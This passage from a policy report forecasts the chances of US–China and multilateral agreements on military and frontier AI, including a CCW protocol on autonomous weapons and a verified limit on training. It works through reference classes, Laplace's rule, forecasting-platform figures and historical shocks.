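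Most of the twelve AI texts do not limit a weapon, so it is misleading to compare their number with the number of arms control agreements. The nuclear statement comes closest to doing so because it rules out one use of AI, but it leaves both countries free to develop any system. The Shenzhen understanding might go further, depending on what the leaders meant. All twelve texts appeared in under four years, a much higher rate than the six or so agreements a decade in the Uppsala arms control database.

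The United States and China both joined six of the twelve texts. Four of those are broad statements of principle or create bodies for discussion, one sets up a channel for messages, and one rules out something neither government had announced it intended to do. The table leaves out efforts that produced no agreement, such as the proposed treaties on training large models, so it can't be used to calculate a success rate for stricter proposals.

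### Have governments changed their conduct?

The summits seem to have affected institutions. Britain and the United States announced AI safety institutes to test advanced models around the time of the Bletchley meeting, though the two governments had mostly made that decision on their own and the declaration did not require it. The countries at Bletchley also commissioned an international scientific report on AI risks, whose first full edition appeared in January 2025. At the Seoul summit, 16 AI companies promised to publish safety frameworks, and many did, but this changed the companies' conduct without changing the limits states place on themselves.

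In Seoul, ministers promised to develop proposals by the Paris summit on the thresholds at which a model's risks would become severe. The Paris statement contained no such thresholds.

Other agreements confirmed what their members already did. The EU can meet its obligations under the Council of Europe convention by applying the AI Act, and it formally declared in its ratification that it will do so. The Pentagon updated its rules on autonomous weapons in January 2023, a month before the United States asked others to endorse similar practices. The United States committed to human control of nuclear launches in 2022, two years before its statement with China. China's promise was new, but outsiders cannot check whether it changed anything.

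The agreements of autumn 2026 are too recent to judge. There is no public record of either government using the incident channel. The one visible change in American policy was toward more competition. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips. There is also no public evidence that any of these texts has led a government to cancel a military AI programme, as the Pentagon did with its rifle-mounted laser during the Vienna talks of 1995.

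## What the record predicts for AI agreements

The United States and China will very probably endorse another non-binding text on AI by the end of 2030, but they are unlikely to sign a verified limit on training frontier models by then. The table gives estimated probabilities for four possible agreements, calculated for this report from the record described so far.

| Event | By the end of 2030 | By the end of 2035 |
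|---|---|---|
| New non-binding text on military or frontier AI, endorsed by the United States and China | 92% (86–98%) | 98% (95–99%) |
| Binding CCW protocol on autonomous weapons | 6% (3–18%) | 12% (5–36%) |
| Treaty on autonomous weapons outside the CCW, without the major powers | 16% (8–25%) | 32% (15–50%) |
| Binding, verified US–China limit on frontier AI training | 3% (1–8%) | 10% (3–25%) |

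The ranges in brackets show roughly what other reasonable inputs would give. There are too few cases to calculate statistical confidence intervals.

Each event needs a definition strict enough that two people would agree on whether it had happened:

- The non-binding text must be published after 5 December 2026 and deal mainly with military AI or frontier models. Matching statements that the two governments issue separately count, but remarks to reporters do not. The Shenzhen understanding would therefore count only if the governments published it.
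- The CCW protocol counts once the parties adopt it, even if it has not entered into force.
- The outside treaty counts once at least 30 states adopt a binding text, provided that the United States, Russia and China have all stayed out by the date in question.
- The limit on training counts once both governments sign an agreement that binds them legally, restricts some training of frontier models, and lets each check on the other by some means besides the other's own reports.

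All four definitions concern what states sign. None requires that anybody's behaviour change.

### A CCW protocol, worked in full

The CCW's parties have discussed autonomous weapons for 13 years without adopting a protocol. For the four years to the end of 2030, Laplace's rule gives

4 / (13 + 4 + 1) = 4/18, or about 22%.

For the nine years to the end of 2035 it gives 9/23, or 39%.

The CCW's wider record is no reason to change the starting rate of 22%, because it supports estimates on either side of that figure. Its members have adopted three texts in about 26 years of talks, and at that rate the chance of at least one in four years is 1 − (23/26)⁴, or 39%. But the last of the three dates from 2003, and an estimate based only on the 23 years without a new text since then is 4/28, or 14%.

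The new mandate's end date lowers the estimate slightly. The expert group has until 2028 to draft an instrument and will probably use all of that time, so the parties are unlikely to adopt anything at their 2027 meeting. That leaves the meetings of 2028, 2029 and 2030, which gives a probability of 3/(13 + 3 + 1), or about 18%. The same correction for 2035 gives 8/22, or 36%. A deadline can also speed up talks, as it did in the Oslo Process, but states can meet this one with a non-binding text.

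The wording of the mandate matters much more. In the earlier comparison, seven of the ten mandates to negotiate led to a treaty, and none of the four weaker ones did. For tallies like these, Laplace's rule puts the chance that the next attempt succeeds at (*s* + 1)/(*n* + 2), after *s* successes in *n* attempts. This gives 8/12, or 67%, for a mandate to negotiate, 1/6, or 17%, for a weaker one, and 8/16, or 50%, for all mandates together. A weaker mandate has about a third of the average chance. The new mandate is a weaker one because Russia had the word "negotiate" removed.

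| Information used | By 2030 | By 2035 |
|---|---|---|
| 13 years without a protocol | 22% | 39% |
| No adoption before late 2028 | 18% | 36% |
| A mandate that does not provide for negotiations | 6% | 12% |

The last step partly double-counts the weak mandates, since the 13 years of waiting also passed under them. Someone who thinks the wait already reflects their weakness would skip this step and keep the estimate at 18%.

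Readers can check the 6% forecast by considering the consensus rule. About 60% of the CCW's finished talks produced a text. If the current talks have the same chance, the forecast implies a 10% chance that every party would let the resulting text be binding. Changing that 10% to 5% would lower the forecast to 3%, and changing it to 30% would raise the forecast to 18%.

Ten per cent seems about right. The parties left the question of legal force to the expert group's recommendation, according to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026). The group works by consensus, so Russia or the United States can block a binding instrument there and again when the parties meet. The laser ban shows that a determined opponent can change its mind within months, but that ban had only one such opponent. A new American president will take office in January 2029, in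 time for two of the three remaining meetings, but could not remove Russia's objection.

### A treaty outside the CCW

Supporters of a treaty who cannot get one by consensus can negotiate elsewhere, but they often don't. The reference class is eight subjects on which consensus talks failed or stalled. Willing states started their own negotiations on three of them (landmines, cluster munitions and nuclear weapons) but not on the other five (biological inspections, anti-vehicle mines, fissile material, weapons in space and state cyber operations). With three successes in eight, the chance that states will start separate negotiations on autonomous weapons is 4/10, or 40%.

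All three separate negotiations produced a treaty, which gives the next one a 4/5 (80%) chance of doing so. Multiplying the two figures gives 32%.

That estimate is for 2035. The 2030 estimate is lower because the governments whose membership would matter most, such as France and Germany, have little reason to leave the CCW while its experts are still drafting. If they wait for the result in late 2028, two years remain. The cluster munitions treaty took 18 months from Norway's announcement to adoption, so two years is enough only if a sponsor acts quickly. Halving the 32% to allow for this gives 16% for 2030.

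Other conditions roughly cancel out. Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favour of a binding instrument, about twice as many as endorsed the Oslo Declaration. But no government has yet offered to lead such a process as Norway did, and fear of Russia and the lack of identifiable victims make it harder to win support for a ban.

Such a treaty would be strong evidence that many states object to autonomous weapons, but weak evidence that armies will stop building them.

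### Another non-binding text

The United States and China have both joined six of the twelve AI texts since February 2023. Two of those, the New Delhi declaration and the resolution on the UN panel, are not mainly about military or frontier AI. The other four appeared within 3.8 years, or about one a year. If such texts arrive at a steady rate of *r* a year, the chance of at least one in *t* years is

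1 − *e*^(−*rt*).

With *r* at 1, the chance is 98% for four years.

However, three of the four texts date from Joe Biden's presidency. Since Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025, the two governments have endorsed only one qualifying text, on the channel for AI incidents. With *r* at 0.5, the chance over four years falls to 86%. The forecast of 92% is the midpoint between this and the higher estimate. Over nine years, even the lower rate gives 99%. The forecast of 98% is slightly lower to allow for a collapse in relations.

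The US and Chinese governments will have plenty of occasions to make agreements on AI, starting with the Miami summit. *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (Wu, 2026) reports that they also agreed in September to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces. That memorandum could easily mention AI.

A text that rules out some use of AI is less likely. Of the four, only the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons did so. A rate of one in 3.8 years gives a 65% chance by the end of 2030 and about 91% by the end of 2035. A vaguer text would be more typical of recent summits. *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (Renshaw and Hunnicutt, 2026) reports that in Shenzhen the American, Chinese and Russian presidents repeated that a nuclear war cannot be won and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks, but gave no date for it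 and made no arms control commitments.

### A verified limit on training

No earlier agreement closely resembles a verified limit on AI training between rivals, so the starting rate depends heavily on which comparison one chooses.

| Reference class | Record | By 2030 | By 2035 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposals to limit AI training, since 2023 | None adopted in 3 years | 50% | 69% |
| US–Soviet limits on nuclear missiles with on-site inspection, 1946–1991 | Two in 45 years | 16% | 33% |
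| Binding arms limits between the United States and China alone, since 1979 | None in 47 years | 8% | 16% |

The first and third rows use Laplace's rule, and the second uses the formula for a steady rate. The first row is almost worthless because Laplace's rule overestimates the chances of new proposals. The Soviet comparison covers the right kind of agreement, but the Soviet Union negotiated with the United States over nuclear weapons for decades, whereas China has long refused formal nuclear talks on the grounds that its arsenal is much smaller. The third class fits best, and this report uses its figures for any kind of weapon as the starting rate.

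Three adjustments follow, all of them judgments. An agreement could be about nuclear weapons or something else instead of AI, which halves the rate. Methods for verifying AI training are unfinished, so there is perhaps a 50% chance that they will be good enough in time for an agreement by 2030, and 80% by 2035. In the other direction, leaders worry more about AI than they did about most earlier technologies, which might raise the rate by half. The results are

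8% × 0.5 × 0.5 × 1.5 = 3% by 2030, and

16% × 0.5 × 0.8 × 1.5 = about 10% by 2035.

Recent commentary mostly supports a low figure. Campbell (2026), in *The Narrow Path to a Trump-Xi AI Deal*, considers a sweeping agreement to slow AI unlikely but sees an opening for cooperation on the worst dangers. After the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent said American laboratories had to keep their lead over China (AsiaOne). Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that China will never accept a slowdown that leaves it permanently in second place, so the United States should be ready to threaten to throttle China's AI progress to get a mutual deal. Such a threat might make China more willing to negotiate, but it could also convince Chinese leaders that the United States wants a limit only to stay ahead.

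The governments may not be seeking a limit. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, wants the talks to produce agreements that constrain China's AI development and, to a modest extent, America's. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* objects that this would turn a dialogue about reducing risks into an arms control negotiation. If officials share Brookings' view, the talks could go well for years without approaching the fourth event.

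### Two published forecasts from 2023

The 2023 forecast that averaged five classes of negotiating times also estimated the chance that the United States and China would negotiate over AI training. It assumed that policy elites and the public in both countries were alarmed enough about extreme risks from AI to make drastic measures possible, and that advocates were pushing hard for an agreement. Under those conditions, it gave a 60% chance that the United States and its allies would settle on a proposal and, if they did, a 70% chance that serious talks with China would begin, for a combined chance of about 40%. Its author looked for data on how often proposed agreements come about, found none, and relied on judgment.

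The forecast put the time from alarm to signature at about four years if talks began, with a 90% interval of two to eight years. The author went below the historical average of 4.5 years because frightened governments would have more reason to hurry.

A follow-up report later in 2023 examined whether the alarm would come in time, considering only policy elites. It estimated a 44% chance that those in the United States were already alarmed enough and a 57% chance for those in China. If neither group was, it estimated a 60% chance that this would change by 2026. Overall, it estimated at least a 40% chance that an agreement would be in operation in time to reduce the danger. This estimate relied on the earlier report's figure of four years, though the follow-up's author would have guessed one or two.

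By the end of 2026, the 60% forecast looks half right. Fear of catastrophe put AI at the top of the agenda for the September meeting between Trump and Xi, according to the Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026). That would have been surprising in 2023. But the forecast required enough alarm to make extreme measures possible, and the two governments have discussed only mild ones. Elites in both countries are worried, but there is little sign yet that either government would stop its own companies from training larger models.

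These estimates allow a second calculation of the chance of a verified limit.

| Input | Value | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Elites are alarmed enough | 60% | Follow-up report |
| Serious talks begin | 40% | 2023 forecast |
| The talks produce an agreement | 70% | Record of mandates to negotiate |
| Both sides sign by the end of 2030 | 50% | Median of four years |
| The agreement is a binding treaty | 60% | The 2023 forecast gave at least 40% to something less formal |

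Multiplying these inputs gives 5% by 2030. If negotiating time follows the skewed (lognormal) distribution the author had in mind, the fourth input rises to about 97% by 2035 and the result is 10%. Both results fall by half if the chance that elites are now alarmed enough is only 30%. The two methods use different evidence and give similar answers, but both depend on personal judgments, so their agreement is only mildly reassuring.

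### What forecasting platforms say

People have forecast events similar to the fourth on Metaculus, a website that combines its users' predictions, and on Manifold, a prediction market. The most relevant forecast is from June 2026, when Metaculus showed a 9% chance that the United States and China would agree to limit frontier AI development before 2029.

An older Metaculus question, *Will any AI regulation treaty that controls or monitors AI development*, was about a treaty signed by both the US and China. Later versions appear as *Will the US and China be party to any AI regulation treaty* (2024) and in the Metaculus collection *Forecasting AI Futures*. The Manifold market *Will there be an international moratorium on frontier AGI development* is about an enforced halt to training or deploying AI above some threshold.

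| Event | Date of estimate | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| US–China agreement to limit frontier AI (Metaculus, 144 forecasters) | June 2026 | 9% before 2029 |
| AI treaty signed by both (Metaculus, 19 forecasters) | January 2025 | 35% before 2030, 59% before 2035 |
| Both party to an AI treaty (Metaculus) | July 2025 | 19% before 2030, 30% before 2035 |
| Both party to an AI treaty (Metaculus, 22 forecasters) | August 2025 | 16% before 2030, 25% before 2035 |
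| International moratorium (Manifold) | March 2026 | 23% by the end of 2033 |

The drop from 35% to 16% within eight months is a reason for caution about the treaty figures. Part of the drop may come from the wording, since a state can sign a treaty without becoming a party to it. The Trump administration's arrival in January 2025 may also have contributed. With about 20 forecasters, a few changes of mind can move the result a lot. Manifold's market is also thinly traded.

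The 9% estimate comes from more forecasters. It covers about two and a half years, and at the same annual rate the probability would be 16% by the end of 2030 and 30% by the end of 2035. Those figures are much higher than the 3% and 10% above, but the Metaculus question covers agreements of any kind, so a voluntary promise between presidents might count. If the Metaculus estimate is right, a forecast of 3% by the end of 2030 implies that about a fifth of such agreements would be both binding and verified. That share may be somewhat too low, which is a good reason to keep 8% within the range.

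A new institution seems more likely than a limit. In July 2026, the Metaculus forecast was a 35% chance that a new international organization focused on AI safety, with at least three G7 members, would be established before 2029. The main argument against such an organization was American opposition, and the main argument for it was that an AI disaster might force governments to cooperate.

All of these estimates predate the September and November summits. Readers can get newer ones by asking an AI forecaster about each of the four definitions. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) says that the best AI forecasters now match or beat top human forecasters on standard questions, but that nobody yet knows how well they handle conditional questions, such as how an accident would change the chance of a treaty.

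### Which reference class matters most

The choice of reference class matters most for the limit on training, where the starting rate for 2030 runs from 8% to 50%. Even excluding the implausible 50%, the Soviet comparison gives twice the rate of the Chinese one. Which comparison fits better depends on whether the United States and China resemble the superpowers of 1946 or those of 1985. The United States and the Soviet Union took 41 years to get from the first plan for international control to a missile treaty with inspectors, but only four more to reach the next one.

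Possible base rates for the CCW protocol range from 14% to 39%, but adjusting for the weak mandate changes the forecast more than the choice of base rate does. If states obtained a negotiating mandate in 2028, the forecast for 2035 should rise to at least 30%.

The estimate for a treaty negotiated outside the CCW depends on whether autonomous weapons are more like landmines or space weapons. The three subjects that stalled in the CCW (landmines, cluster munitions and anti-vehicle mines) give a 24% chance of a treaty by 2030. Space weapons and cyber operations, the two emerging technologies on the list, give 10%. Campaigners have tried to make autonomous weapons a humanitarian issue like landmines, while the military powers treat them as a technology whose value they are still discovering. Both descriptions are partly accurate, so the forecast lies between 10% and 24%.

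No plausible choice makes the non-binding text unlikely or the verified limit probable by 2030.

### What a serious accident would do

Past shocks have sometimes led to agreements within months, but usually to modest ones. This record gives only limited support to the view, common among people who hope for a strict agreement, that a disaster would make one possible.

| Shock | What followed | Time taken |
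|---|---|---|
| Atomic bombing of Japan, 1945 | Plans for international control failed | – |
| Cuban Missile Crisis, 1962 | US–Soviet hotline, then a partial nuclear test ban | 8 and 10 months |
| Anthrax leak at Sverdlovsk, 1979 | No new agreement on inspections | – |
| Chernobyl nuclear accident, 1986 | Conventions on reporting accidents and giving help | 5 months |
| Gas attack on Halabja, Iraq, 1988 | Chemical Weapons Convention | 4½ years |
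| Cluster munitions in Lebanon, 2006 | Oslo treaty, but no CCW protocol | 21 months |
| NotPetya cyberattack, 2017 | No treaty | – |

This list covers only well-known cases, so four out of seven is not a success rate. The differences between the cases are more useful. In the two fastest, governments gave up little by agreeing. After Chernobyl they promised to warn each other about accidents but accepted no limits on reactors. The test ban came quickly partly because the superpowers had been discussing one since 1958. They also left out underground tests, which had been the main reason for demanding inspections.

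A shock helped less when governments disagreed about what had happened. The leak at Sverdlovsk came from a Soviet military laboratory and killed more than 60 people, but the Soviet government blamed contaminated meat for over a decade. An AI accident could be even easier to deny, because the evidence might be software and logs held by only one company or government. If the accident looked like an attack, it could worsen relations between rivals.

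The same shock can also lead to a treaty in one forum but not in another. Cluster munition casualties in Lebanon gave Norway a reason to organise a treaty, but they did not produce a CCW protocol, which required consensus. An accident in which an autonomous weapon killed many civilians would therefore raise the chance of a treaty outside the CCW more than the chance of a CCW protocol, unless it changed Russia's position. If it raised the chance of separate negotiations from 40% to 70%, the forecast for an outside treaty by 2035 would rise from 32% to 56%.

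Time is the main obstacle to a limit on training. Suppose an accident in mid-2027 alarmed everyone who mattered, raising the first input in the earlier chain of probabilities to 100%. Three and a half years would remain before the end of 2030. If negotiations typically took four years, the chance of signing within that time would be about 38%, and the full chain would give only a 6% chance of a limit by the end of 2030 and 16% by 2035. If fear cut the typical negotiation to two years, the 2030 figure would rise to 15%. Preparing verification methods before an accident could also shorten negotiations, so it could matter about as much as the accident itself.

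Even a disaster may not alarm governments into acting. In August 2025, forecasters on Metaculus gave a 78% chance that governments would respond inadequately if AI killed more than a million people before 2050. Only 34 people had answered, and "inadequately" leaves much to interpretation, but the plans of 1945 and 1946 failed after a shock of comparable size. If an AI accident does lead to an agreement within a year, it will most likely be a commitment to report future accidents.
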